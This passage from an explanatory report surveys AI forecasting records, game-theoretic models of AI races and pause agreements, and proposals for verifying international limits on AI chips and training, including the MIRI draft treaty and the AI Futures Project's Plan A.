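AI has mostly gained abilities that a computer can measure sooner than forecasters predicted, but several changes in the workplace have not arrived by their predicted dates. The ledger counts as misses both Hinton's prediction about radiologists, who are still working, and Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Todd notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on employment or economic output by now. This pattern is consistent with AI being able to do a task before it can replace a worker, although the ledger has only five settled predictions, which were chosen because they were widely publicized.

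*AI 2027* has a mixed record. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75%. The AI blog Second Thoughts pointed out that, by their own estimate, AI was giving programmers only 17% of the predicted speed-up, and that much of the 65% came from benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The scenario's defenders replied that the leading companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. The low figure for coding matters more than revenue because the scenario depends on AI speeding up research. It also helps to explain why METR's November estimate had such a large effect.

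In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published a forecast of human-level AI based on how much computing it might need, which she estimated by comparison with biology. A retrospective quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* finds that she was close on spending and on the price of computing. But she assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, mainly on the basis of one paper about image recognition. The real figure was about 200%, and this error was enough to make her forecast too slow. Over five years, improvement of 30% a year compounds to a 3.7-fold gain, while 200% a year compounds to a 243-fold gain.

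Older surveys show how much opinion has changed. At a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 41% of those voting said machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report those votes alongside their own survey from 2012 and 2013, in which 170 of 549 people replied. The median respondent gave 2040 as the year by which there was an even chance of AI that could do most professions as well as a typical person. Among the most-cited AI researchers who replied, the median was 2050. Müller and Bostrom also mention that predictions tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, regardless of when they are made, which is a reason to doubt that survey dates reflect much calculation.

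Specialists have done somewhat better than generalists so far. In Todd's scoring, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Allowing six to 18 months for events the company heads promised within six would have produced good forecasts. They have an interest in sounding optimistic, but they also see models before anyone else does. Superforecasters usually do well by assuming that the future will resemble the past, but this works poorly when a trend speeds up. They may be regaining their advantage, since by spring 2026 they expected the eight-hour horizon two years sooner than the experts did.

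None of this tests the forecasts that matter most. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has few resolved forecasts to calibrate against, and because AGI has not arrived, no prediction of when it will arrive has been confirmed. Someone who accurately predicts next year's benchmark scores may still be wrong about what AI will be able to do in 2040.

### Views on the speed of progress

AI Impacts also asked 675 of its 2023 respondents what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current speed and 38% a faster one. Most of those who wanted a slower rate chose "somewhat slower", and only 5% of the 675 chose "much slower".

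Opinion may have shifted since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The two surveys are not directly comparable, because the 2023 question was about AI progress in general, and a researcher could want both faster progress in medical imaging and a halt to larger frontier models. In a public poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

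Forecasters are less sure that governments will act on such views. In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* reported that foreign policy experts disagreed about almost everything except that governments were failing to keep pace with AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the LEAP experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that a major government would restrict the release of an AI system by 2030, although such a restriction would not necessarily slow development.

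## Economic models of AI races and agreements to pause

The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" want tools to slow AI down, yet their employers keep releasing stronger models. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can explain this without assuming that anyone is reckless. A developer may want everyone to slow down but still have good reason not to slow down alone.

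### Why each side may race

Suppose two countries, A and B, each decide whether to pause their most advanced AI work or to advance. The payoffs below come from an example in Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), and each cell lists A's payoff first.

| | B pauses | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| A advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

If B pauses, A gets 3.2 by advancing and only 2.5 by pausing. If B advances, A gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by pausing. A therefore does better by advancing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both advance and get 1.0, although each would get 2.5 if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

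Each country gets 1 for surviving and up to 4 for controlling the technology, but gets neither in a catastrophe. The countries share control equally unless only one advances, in which case that country gets all of it. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. A mutual pause is therefore worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and advancing alone is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2.

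Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, gives a computer-checked proof that racing is the only stable outcome of a single-round game when each side does better by racing, whatever the others do, and all would be better off if everyone held back. Whether AI development meets these conditions depends on the real payoffs, which the proof does not establish.

### When the shared danger is large

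If one country advancing alone brought a 40% chance of catastrophe instead of 20%, that country's payoff would fall to 0.6 × 5 − 0.8 = 2.2. That is less than the 2.5 from a mutual pause, so each country would want to pause if it expected the other to. It would still want to race if it expected the other to race, because waiting would now yield only 0.4. This game, known as a stag hunt, has two stable outcomes, a mutual pause and a race, and which one occurs depends on what each country expects the other to do.

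With these payoffs, one game becomes the other when the risk from one country advancing alone exceeds 34%. If the risk from both countries racing also exceeded 60%, pausing would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) that people too readily assume an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Rushing while the rival holds back therefore raises your risk of extinction by 40 percentage points. A government that announces that its rival will never cooperate may cause the race it expects.

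This argument works only if governments believe the danger is large. A government that accepted the 5% median from AI Impacts' 2023 survey would still face a prisoner's dilemma under Gan's payoffs.

### When cheating can be seen

Monitoring can also deter cheating. Suppose a country that advances in secret gets 3.2 if it escapes notice and 1.0, the value of an open race, if it is caught. If the chance of being caught is q, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2q on average. This equals 2.5, the value of complying, when q is about 32%. Inspectors who would catch one cheat in three would therefore deter a government that makes this calculation, although a government that cheated anyway would escape notice about two times in three.

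Repeated dealings can have the same effect. If the countries faced the same choice every year and any breach led to permanent racing, they would do better to comply as long as each gave next year at least 32% as much weight as this year. However, repetition does not help if one secret advance can settle the contest permanently, as some people expect superintelligence to do.

### An early model of cutting corners

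Developers also choose how carefully to work, and a careless one may finish sooner. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice for n teams. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

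Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A small cut in safety, ε, raises a team's chance of winning by about ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster in the 1/n of cases that the team would have won anyway. Gain and loss balance when

s = μ/(en)

Teams choose full safety if this comes to more than 1. Setting μ to 1 in the paper's formulas gives these chances of disaster:

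| Enmity | What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 50% | 80% |
| 1 | Every team's capability | 67% | 83% |
| 0.5 | Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| 0.5 | Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

In the model, disaster is more likely when there are more teams and when they are more hostile to each other. It is also more likely when teams know more about each other's progress, because a leader that sees a rival close behind takes more risks to stay ahead. The leading AI companies are in a similar position, since their benchmark scores are public and close together. But the teams in the model cannot make agreements, and rivals that want to agree on a pause need information about each other to check whether the others are complying.

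### How long a pause agreement could last

Gan's paper is about whether such an agreement would survive. In its scenario, a follower country is six months behind the leader. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. If the leader halts, diffusion slows as the gap closes because there is less left to learn. The follower must then rely on its own research, which is slower, so it takes 12 months to catch up.

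If the follower's own research runs at a steady speed, the ratio of this catch-up time to the original lead is

(1 + u) · ln(1 + u)/u

where u is diffusion divided by the follower's own research at the moment of the halt. Gan took both the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgement and worked backwards. A ratio of 2 requires a u of about 3.9, which means that diffusion supplies 80% of the follower's progress. The full model, in which research accelerates, gives 81% at the start. That figure is an inference from two guesses. With the same catch-up time, a four-month lead would imply 94% and an eight-month lead 58%.

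Suppose both countries agree to pause for 36 months but keep adding chips and data centres. In the model, compute doubles every six months, and four times the compute makes research twice as fast. Neither country's AI improves during the pause, so the visible gap stays the same. But the later a secret project starts, the more compute it has and the less time it needs to reach the leader's frozen level. The leader has to discover the project and respond within that time.

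As this period shrinks, monitoring must intensify to keep the chance of detection at 32%. Gan assumes that each country pays a monitoring cost equal to 27 times the average number of findings per month that monitoring would produce if someone were cheating.

| Month of the pause | Months left to respond | Findings needed per month | Payoff after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
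| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

An open race is worth 1.0, so the countries are no longer willing to pay for enough monitoring from month 18.9, when the time to respond drops below 6.9 months. If monitoring costs half as much, a response time of about 3.4 months is enough and cooperation can last until month 31.8. After that, the pause is due to end before a country that cheated could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement cannot begin.

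How long cooperation lasts also depends on other terms. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme after discovering a breach, cooperation ends at month 10.9. If both countries also commit to matching safety research and can verify it, cooperation lasts until month 25.5. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, a proposed US–China agreement, would need a pause that holds for five years.

Evenly matched rivals find it harder to reach an agreement. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. As a result, no agreement can begin at the original monitoring cost, but one can if that cost is halved.

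All these dates depend on scenario assumptions. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The risks in the payoff table are also much milder than those in the paper's own scenario, where a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. With the scenario's risks, a leader that caught a rival cheating would at first prefer to stay paused because joining the race would be too dangerous, so its threat to restart would not deter cheating. Cooperation would become possible at month 6.1, once safety research had made a race less deadly, and would stop being possible after month 10.4.

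Even under conditions that favour cooperation, mutual racing remains a stable outcome. The model shows when an agreement could hold, but not that governments would reach one.

### Limits in one country

A country that limits AI development on its own can reduce the danger, but some limits increase it. In Gan's scenario, the leading country needs 18 months at full speed to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If it pauses for 12 months and continues its safety research while the follower races, the global chance of catastrophe falls from 80% to 29%.

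Gan also tests a ceiling on monthly risk and a rule that AI research may use only models from some months earlier. For the leader's AI alone, the ceiling reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 65%, and the rule reduces it to 68%. With the follower racing, the ceiling raises the global chance from 80% to 97%, and the rule raises it to 87%. Both limits slow the leader mainly near the end, when AI is most capable and each month is most dangerous, which gives the follower time to catch up and add its own risk.

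Steady restraint works better in this scenario. If the leader devotes 5% of its compute to making AI more capable and 25% to safety throughout, the global chance of catastrophe falls to 41%. But at the slowest steady pace that keeps the leader ahead, the chance is 67%, and nearly all of that risk comes from the follower. These results are good reason to judge a national rule by its effect on rivals as well as on domestic companies, but the percentages depend on the AI Futures Project's guess that unrestrained development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe.

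### What builds up during a pause

A common objection to pausing is that chips and ideas accumulate during the pause, so AI jumps ahead when it ends. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, warns that such a jump could be riskier than steady progress because people would have had no chance to adapt to weaker systems first.

Gan's equations give an idea of how large the jump might be. After a two-year pause, compute is 16 times as large and research at a given level of capability is four times as fast. The climb that would have taken 18 months then takes about six and a half, ending 30.5 months after the pause began. The two-year pause therefore delays the outcome by about a year.

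The essay *Against "argument from overhang risk"* replies that a pause can gain time even if some catching up follows, and that the objection assumes people would learn something from the intermediate models that helps with dangerous ones. Gan's model cannot settle this dispute because it assigns danger to each gain in capability and to each month spent with capable AI, but adds none for faster gains. If courts, companies and security services need time to adjust to each step, a sudden jump in capability is more dangerous than the model implies.

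If a pause also limited chip production, fewer chips would build up during it, and a gradual restart would spread out the effect of whatever did build up. Carlsmith prefers rules that apply at every new level of capability, with a way to approve the next step once it is safe enough. He rejects one long pause followed by the same race as before.

Ideas are harder to restrict than chips. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, someone with a tenth of a paused leader's compute could catch up in a little over two years, and someone with a hundredth in about four and a half. This progress would probably slow during a pause, because fewer people would work on capabilities, and they would have less compute. Carlsmith therefore thinks a large coalition could prevent dangerous development for at least a few years, but doubts that a pause could last for decades.

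### The cost of delayed benefits

About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom argues that superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing disease and ageing. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a fatal condition. Suppose that people have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 if superintelligence went well. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it at once raises life expectancy when

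(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%.

Bostrom's calculation compares launching an AI system now with never launching it. When he also allows for waiting, the best delay depends mainly on how fast the risk falls. A short wait is enough if safety work reduces the risk a lot. If it reduces the risk very little, more people die during the wait for almost no gain. In many of his cases, the best choice is to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it.

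Whether a delay is worthwhile also depends on the death rate during it. Bostrom's 40 years correspond to an annual death rate of 2.5%, while Carlsmith uses the current worldwide rate of about 0.75%. If a year's delay cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 18.5%, it would be worthwhile at Carlsmith's rate but not at Bostrom's.

Counting future generations strengthens the case for waiting, because extinction would prevent them from ever living. Bostrom's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* counts only people alive today, though he says in the online discussion of the paper that he would not endorse this view all things considered. If the aim is humanity's survival, the drawback of delay is the chance that something else, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic, destroys civilisation first. Carlsmith puts this chance at roughly 0.1% a year, so a year's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced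 the danger from AI by more than that. He thinks a delay of a few years would easily meet this condition.

Waiting until AI is almost certainly safe could be a mistake. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. People who care only about their own survival should accept even more risk, which suggests that the leaders of a company or country might launch AI too early even if they assess the danger correctly.

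### Whether to pause or slow down

Safety researchers may also need stronger models to study. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists the objection that safety work probably goes best just before developers build dangerous AI. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once researchers can test the real system. An early pause would miss this benefit, and people who thought the pause was useless might refuse to pause again later.

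For these reasons, some people prefer a slowdown to a pause. One proposal is to spread as much progress as was made in 2025 over five to ten years. Researchers would keep getting new models to study, and nobody would have to guess the right moment to stop. Chips and ideas also wouldn't pile up for years during a pause and then all be put to use when it ended. Workers and schools would have more time to adapt.

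Supporters of a pause reply that present models already give safety researchers plenty of unsolved problems. If that work stalled, governments could end the pause and let capability rise slowly. A halt is also simpler to write into law than a limit on the rate of progress. Waiting for stronger models would also leave less time to respond to cheating, because the follower's catch-up time in Gan's full-speed race falls from 12 months to as little as 9.9.

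Carlsmith's proposal combines parts of both. While development was restrained, safety research on real AI systems would continue, much of it done by AI, and developers would need approval for each further step. Approval is hard to arrange between rival countries, because proving that a system is safe may reveal how it works. A complete halt avoids that problem at first, but the countries would face it when they wanted to resume.

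### Which assumptions drive the results

Economic models of AI races are useful for checking whether an argument is consistent and which way a change in conditions pushes the outcome. They are much weaker evidence about dates and probabilities, because changing one assumption can reverse the advice drawn from them.

| Result | Key assumption | Result if the assumption changes |
|---|---|---|
| A two-year mutual pause cuts the chance of catastrophe to 7% (Gan) | The first country to finish ends the danger from both | 79% if the other country's AI stays dangerous until it finishes too |
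| Cooperation can last until month 18.9 (Gan) | The countries would share control equally after a race | Month 10.8 if the leader would get 55% |
| Two hostile, uninformed teams have a 50% chance of disaster (Armstrong and colleagues) | Capability varies no more than safety (μ = 1) | No disaster if capability varies twice as much |
| Launching at once is worthwhile up to a 97% risk (Bostrom) | Success extends remaining life to 1,400 years | 33% if it extends life from 40 years to 60 |

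Gan's finding that the time to respond shrinks is more robust than any of these figures, because it requires only that compute keeps growing and that a secret project can use it. The finding holds in every variant where the countries had any time to respond.

Gan's model counts the resources that monitoring uses, but not the military and commercial secrets it might expose. The model also omits the harms that worry Carlsmith most. A body strong enough to stop AI projects everywhere could abuse its power, and restraint by democracies could help authoritarian states catch up or take the lead.

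## Technical studies of whether limits on AI could be checked

Gan's model assumes that inspectors with enough resources can find a secret AI project. Most proposals for finding one start with tracking the chips it would need.

### Why most proposals regulate chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes how few companies can make the specialised chips that frontier models require. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Only ASML sells the lithography machines that print their finest patterns. China has its own emerging supply chain, which already produces some notable AI chips.

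Relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). These centres are hard to hide because they are huge and use so much electricity. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find centres with as few as 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip usually used as a unit of AI computing power.

Training is easier to restrict than use because it takes far more hardware. Barnett writes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Compute is still an imperfect target, since governments want to limit dangerous abilities. Scher and colleagues would prefer to do that directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

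### The MIRI draft agreement

A November 2025 paper by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) includes a draft treaty. The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using existing AI. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and each could veto the decisions of its technical body.

The draft begins with limits on training:

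| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the code and data first |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The ban starts at less than a hundredth of the compute used in the largest training runs of 2025. It would have covered DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues set the threshold low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because improving methods get more out of the same compute. The last row covers the 50 to 100 models that had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Governments cannot recall those with public weights, but they could prevent developers from greatly improving them. The technical body could allow exceptions for uses such as medical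 technology or self-driving cars.

The next step is chip consolidation, which would give countries 120 days to bring every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger centre and use them remotely. The rule would affect few individuals, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

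The limit of 16 chips follows from the training limits. Under realistic but optimistic assumptions, a cluster of that size performs about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. The time it needs to reach the level that requires approval is

10²² / (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 633,000 seconds

or about a week. Reaching the banned level would take a hundred times as long, about two years.

Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to a declared site, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could not normally sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement. The United States and China could also cap annual production so no country could build enough capacity to race ahead after withdrawing.

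Inside the declared centres, chips could run existing models but not do banned training. Inspectors would use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some declared jobs to see whether the results matched. Slower cables between chips would help, because training with 2025 methods moves much more data between chips than running a model does. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

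Better methods would eventually make these limits ineffective, so the draft also restricts research that advances general AI or makes verification harder. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research. Governments would monitor them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Medium-sized training runs could use only techniques on an approved list, and an unfamiliar technique would be evidence of forbidden research.

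Enforcement starts with diplomacy and sanctions. If a country kept working towards superintelligence, members could take stronger action to disrupt the project, which Barnett says might in extreme cases mean military force.

Scher and colleagues believed that the agreement would have been technically sufficient in 2025, but that neither government was worried enough to sign it. The technical problem has probably become harder since then. The draft lets people run existing models freely, on the assumption that none is catastrophically dangerous. Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it can substantially help to develop a harmful successor, and governments would have to monitor inference as well if such a model existed. AI already writes most of Anthropic's code, so negotiators could no longer assume that existing models are safe to exempt.

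### What inspectors could do now

Some of the necessary tools exist, while others need years of work or depend on governments accepting something they normally refuse.

| Status | Measures |
|---|---|
| Possible now | Finding large data centres; tracing chips through sales records; posting inspectors and cameras; switching chips off |
| Needs development | Monitors that tell training from inference and withstand tampering by a state; chips that reliably prove where they are |
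| Unsolved | Proving that a developer has deleted every copy of a model |
| Needs political consent | Access to military sites; showing training code to a rival; limits on research |

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design that uses random checks to keep costs down. Devices record the traffic to and from the chips, and the operator commits to the records before learning which ones inspectors will examine. Inspectors then repeat a random sample of the jobs on isolated computers. Suppose they check one job in 1,000 and recognise every forbidden job they check. A developer who ran 1,000 forbidden jobs would have a 37% chance of escaping detection (0.999^1000). With 5,000 forbidden jobs, the chance falls to 0.7%. Large training runs involve so much computation that a small sample could catch them, but random checks are useless at a data centre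 that inspectors do not know about.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop on-chip monitoring mechanisms that would hold up against a capable state. They had seen little progress since that estimate appeared in 2024. Until such mechanisms exist, inspectors need physical access. Even then, inspectors may be unable to check some uses of AI. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons, but argues that research now could make other agreements cheaper and less of a security risk.

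### How limits could stop working

Barnett, who also works at MIRI, examines what could make restraint impossible by the time governments want it. Smuggled chips are one problem because they leave no formal sales records. The risk depends on how many chips are missing, whatever their share of the total. If the world had the equivalent of 10 million H100s, inspectors who tracked 99% of them would still miss 100,000, enough to train a frontier model.

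Better algorithms would make smaller numbers of chips dangerous. Suppose that a training run needs 100,000 chips today and that methods become g times as efficient each year. If the run takes the same length of time, the number of chips it needs after t years is

100,000 / g^t

This falls to 100 when t = ln(1,000)/ln(g). Barnett cites estimates of g from 3 to 60, which give about 6.3 years and 1.7 years respectively. The table also gives Scher and colleagues' judgement of how hard it is to find a cluster of each size.

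| Chips needed | Improving 3-fold a year | Improving 60-fold a year | Finding the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Today | Today | Easy |
| 10,000 | 2.1 years | 7 months | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 4.2 years | 1.1 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 6.3 years | 1.7 years | Hard |
| 16 | 8.0 years | 2.1 years | Allowed without monitoring |

The 60-fold rate is MIRI's figure for catching up with existing abilities, so it should not be used to predict when a small cluster could produce the world's best model. Methods that work best at large scale would also slow the fall in the number of chips needed. But even the slower rate would make a fixed threshold ineffective within a decade. If limits on research cut the improvement to 1.5-fold a year, the number of chips needed for the run would take 17 years to fall to 100. The MIRI draft therefore combines limits on chips with limits on research.

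Distributed training, which spreads one run across many separate sites, could also defeat the limit on cluster size. Governments could respond by lowering the limit or watching internet traffic for signs of such a run, but both would mean more intrusive surveillance. The largest decentralised run so far reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

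Limits on training come too late once someone has published the weights of a dangerous model. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and anyone with a small cluster can run them. Keeping the weights private does not fully solve the problem, because training leaves many copies on different chips, and a government that had deleted every copy would struggle to prove it.

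Barnett rates algorithmic progress and the creation of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. Recovering widely scattered chips would be difficult, while a government that refused inspections could change its mind. Nobody knows exactly where the point of no return lies, so Barnett recommends inexpensive early steps, such as requiring location verification on new chips and encouraging small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips. These steps would not slow AI by themselves, so governments that doubt the need for a halt could still take them to keep a halt possible.

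### Plan A

The AI Futures Project published a rival design, Plan A, in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the plan would delay superintelligence until 2040. The plan is a scenario in which the United States makes wise decisions and China behaves as the authors expect it actually would.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains the main steps of the scenario, to which its writer contributed. The two governments send all new chips to licensed data centres and track down existing chips. The AI Futures Project thinks they could find 98.5% of these. Each country's auditors then inspect the other's centres, with monitoring tools that would take one or two years to prepare. Companies keep training better models under a ceiling on capabilities that both countries raise at the same time.

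*Plan A by AI 2040* describes a scenario in which AI development nearly stops around 2035, when AI matches top human experts at almost all tasks. Vast numbers of these systems, confined to guarded data centres, then work on making superintelligence safe. They succeed by 2040, but the pause could last longer if they needed more time.

The MIRI draft would restrict AI research, while Plan A would require companies to publish their training methods and experiments and keep only the weights and customers' data private. Outsiders could then spot dangerous practices, and rival companies could check each other's work. But a secret project could use the same publications. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic argued that open research would probably produce an algorithm that makes superhuman AI possible on modest hardware. The AI Futures Project replied that Plan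 A also tries to slow algorithmic progress, and that banning researchers from sharing ideas would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

This dispute affects how dangerous the missing 1.5% of chips would be. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion. But if algorithms improved threefold a year, after 3.8 years 1.5% of a country's chips could do as much as all of them can today. If algorithms improved 60-fold a year, reaching that point would take about a year. The project would still have to get from there to superintelligence, but the estimate of more than a decade is plausible only if algorithms improve slowly.

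Cost is a smaller obstacle. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, estimates that the first verification hardware would cost under $10 billion and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre.

Plan A lets countries keep building data centres, so if the agreement collapsed, the resulting race would start with far more compute. As a safeguard, Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, where the other country could seize or destroy them. Chips could also need regular permission from the other country to keep running.

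Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that the importance of this safeguard depends on how dangerous an unrestrained race would be. If the race is 99% likely to kill everyone, extra compute adds little danger. But if the risk is 10%, because a shortage of compute would prevent an intelligence explosion, stockpiled chips could cause the explosion the agreement was meant to prevent. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that deliberately vulnerable data centres invite a first strike, or destruction during a false alarm. This objection is serious because the safeguard would have to work during a crisis, when the governments would have most reason to suspect each other.

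Plan A concedes that a complete halt might be better. The blogger hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, quotes its reasoning that a halt makes sense if the agreement is stable and more capable AI would do little for safety research. Plan A expects such an agreement to collapse within a decade or so. It gives its own proposal, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of adoption, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments adopt it.

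### Auditors inside companies

A more modest approach is to let auditors see what a company is doing without publishing it. *Total research transparency would be nice*, written by a METR employee for Planned Obsolescence, argues that publishing all research would be better for safety, but that companies would lose extremely valuable secrets and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. The employee therefore expects a more limited system of outside auditing, and is especially keen on embedded assessments.

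Under current arrangements, AI companies can withhold a lot from outside evaluators such as METR. For one report on the risk of losing control of AI, METR's staff had to justify each question in advance, and lawyers and communications staff reviewed the companies' answers. The evaluators could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. A friend of the author compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors, without having the blueprints.

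Embedded auditors could notice a new training method that measurements of chips or electricity would not reveal. They could also start work without a treaty. However, they can inspect only companies that admit them, so they cannot show that a rival government has no secret project. Auditing could strengthen an international agreement but could not replace the search for hidden chips.

### How an agreement would end

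Negotiators would also have to decide when to lift the limits. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, found that earlier arms-control and environmental treaties mainly specify how a dissatisfied country can leave, not what must happen before the limits are no longer needed. For AI, the best test would be whether the danger has passed, but that is hard to verify. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but it has no connection to the danger, and developers could spend the time until then preparing to race again.

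Finke recommends a five-year agreement that sets up a new organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members could not agree on them in five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. This leaves a loophole, because a country that wanted to resume racing could reject every proposal and wait for the five years to pass. Five years is also much longer than the 19 months that cooperation lasts in Gan's main scenario.

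A member could withdraw earlier, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events threatened it. Finke chose four months because that is the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. If a country outside the agreement began building one, members would have time to leave and stay ahead. The agreement in the MIRI draft would last much longer, until researchers had a record of solving safety problems over many years and agreed on how to make superintelligence safe.

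### Intrusion, secrets and power

Critics worry that a system able to stop secret AI projects would have to watch everybody. Astral Codex Ten replies that Plan A mainly regulates chips costing about $40,000 each, which phones and laptops do not contain. That answer is good for now but will weaken as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues call monitoring consumer computers morally undesirable and defend limits on research partly as a way to avoid it. Those limits would also be intrusive, because governments would have to question scientists about their work.

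Inspections could also expose commercial and military secrets. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors could not take data or storage devices out of a training facility, and the system would log their access to sensitive material. Cryptographic proofs might eventually let an operator show that a job was legal without revealing its contents. Military sites are harder to inspect, because a country may refuse to open them even if it has nothing to hide. Satellite images and power records could help. Barnett notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive nuclear inspections despite deep distrust.

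The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that China wants an agreement so that it can cheat while American law forces American companies to comply. This is a strong objection to an agreement based on promises. It is weaker for declared data centres, where American inspectors could be present, but remains strong for secret research, which needs few people and leaves much less physical evidence.

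Controls on AI would also concentrate power. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the tracking of chips and researchers, but they argue that without an agreement, one to ten people might control superintelligence. This comparison will persuade only readers who expect superintelligence soon. It also does not solve the problem for smaller countries, which would have to follow rules that the United States and China could change without them. The draft does allow the council to admit more members.

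Even those two governments might not be able to settle their disagreements. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises Plan A for detailing how each country would monitor the other but not how they would decide what to allow. The MIRI draft does have a procedure, which requires both countries to agree to most changes. If they disagreed about whether a new training method was safe, it would stay off the approved list, so either government could block progress indefinitely.

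## What earlier attempts to restrain technologies show

Many people who build or write about AI believe that nobody can stop technological progress, including some who fear the result. If they are right, inspections and treaties are a waste of effort. Governments and scientists have tried to hold back other technologies, and their attempts partly test this belief.

### Why people call AI inevitable

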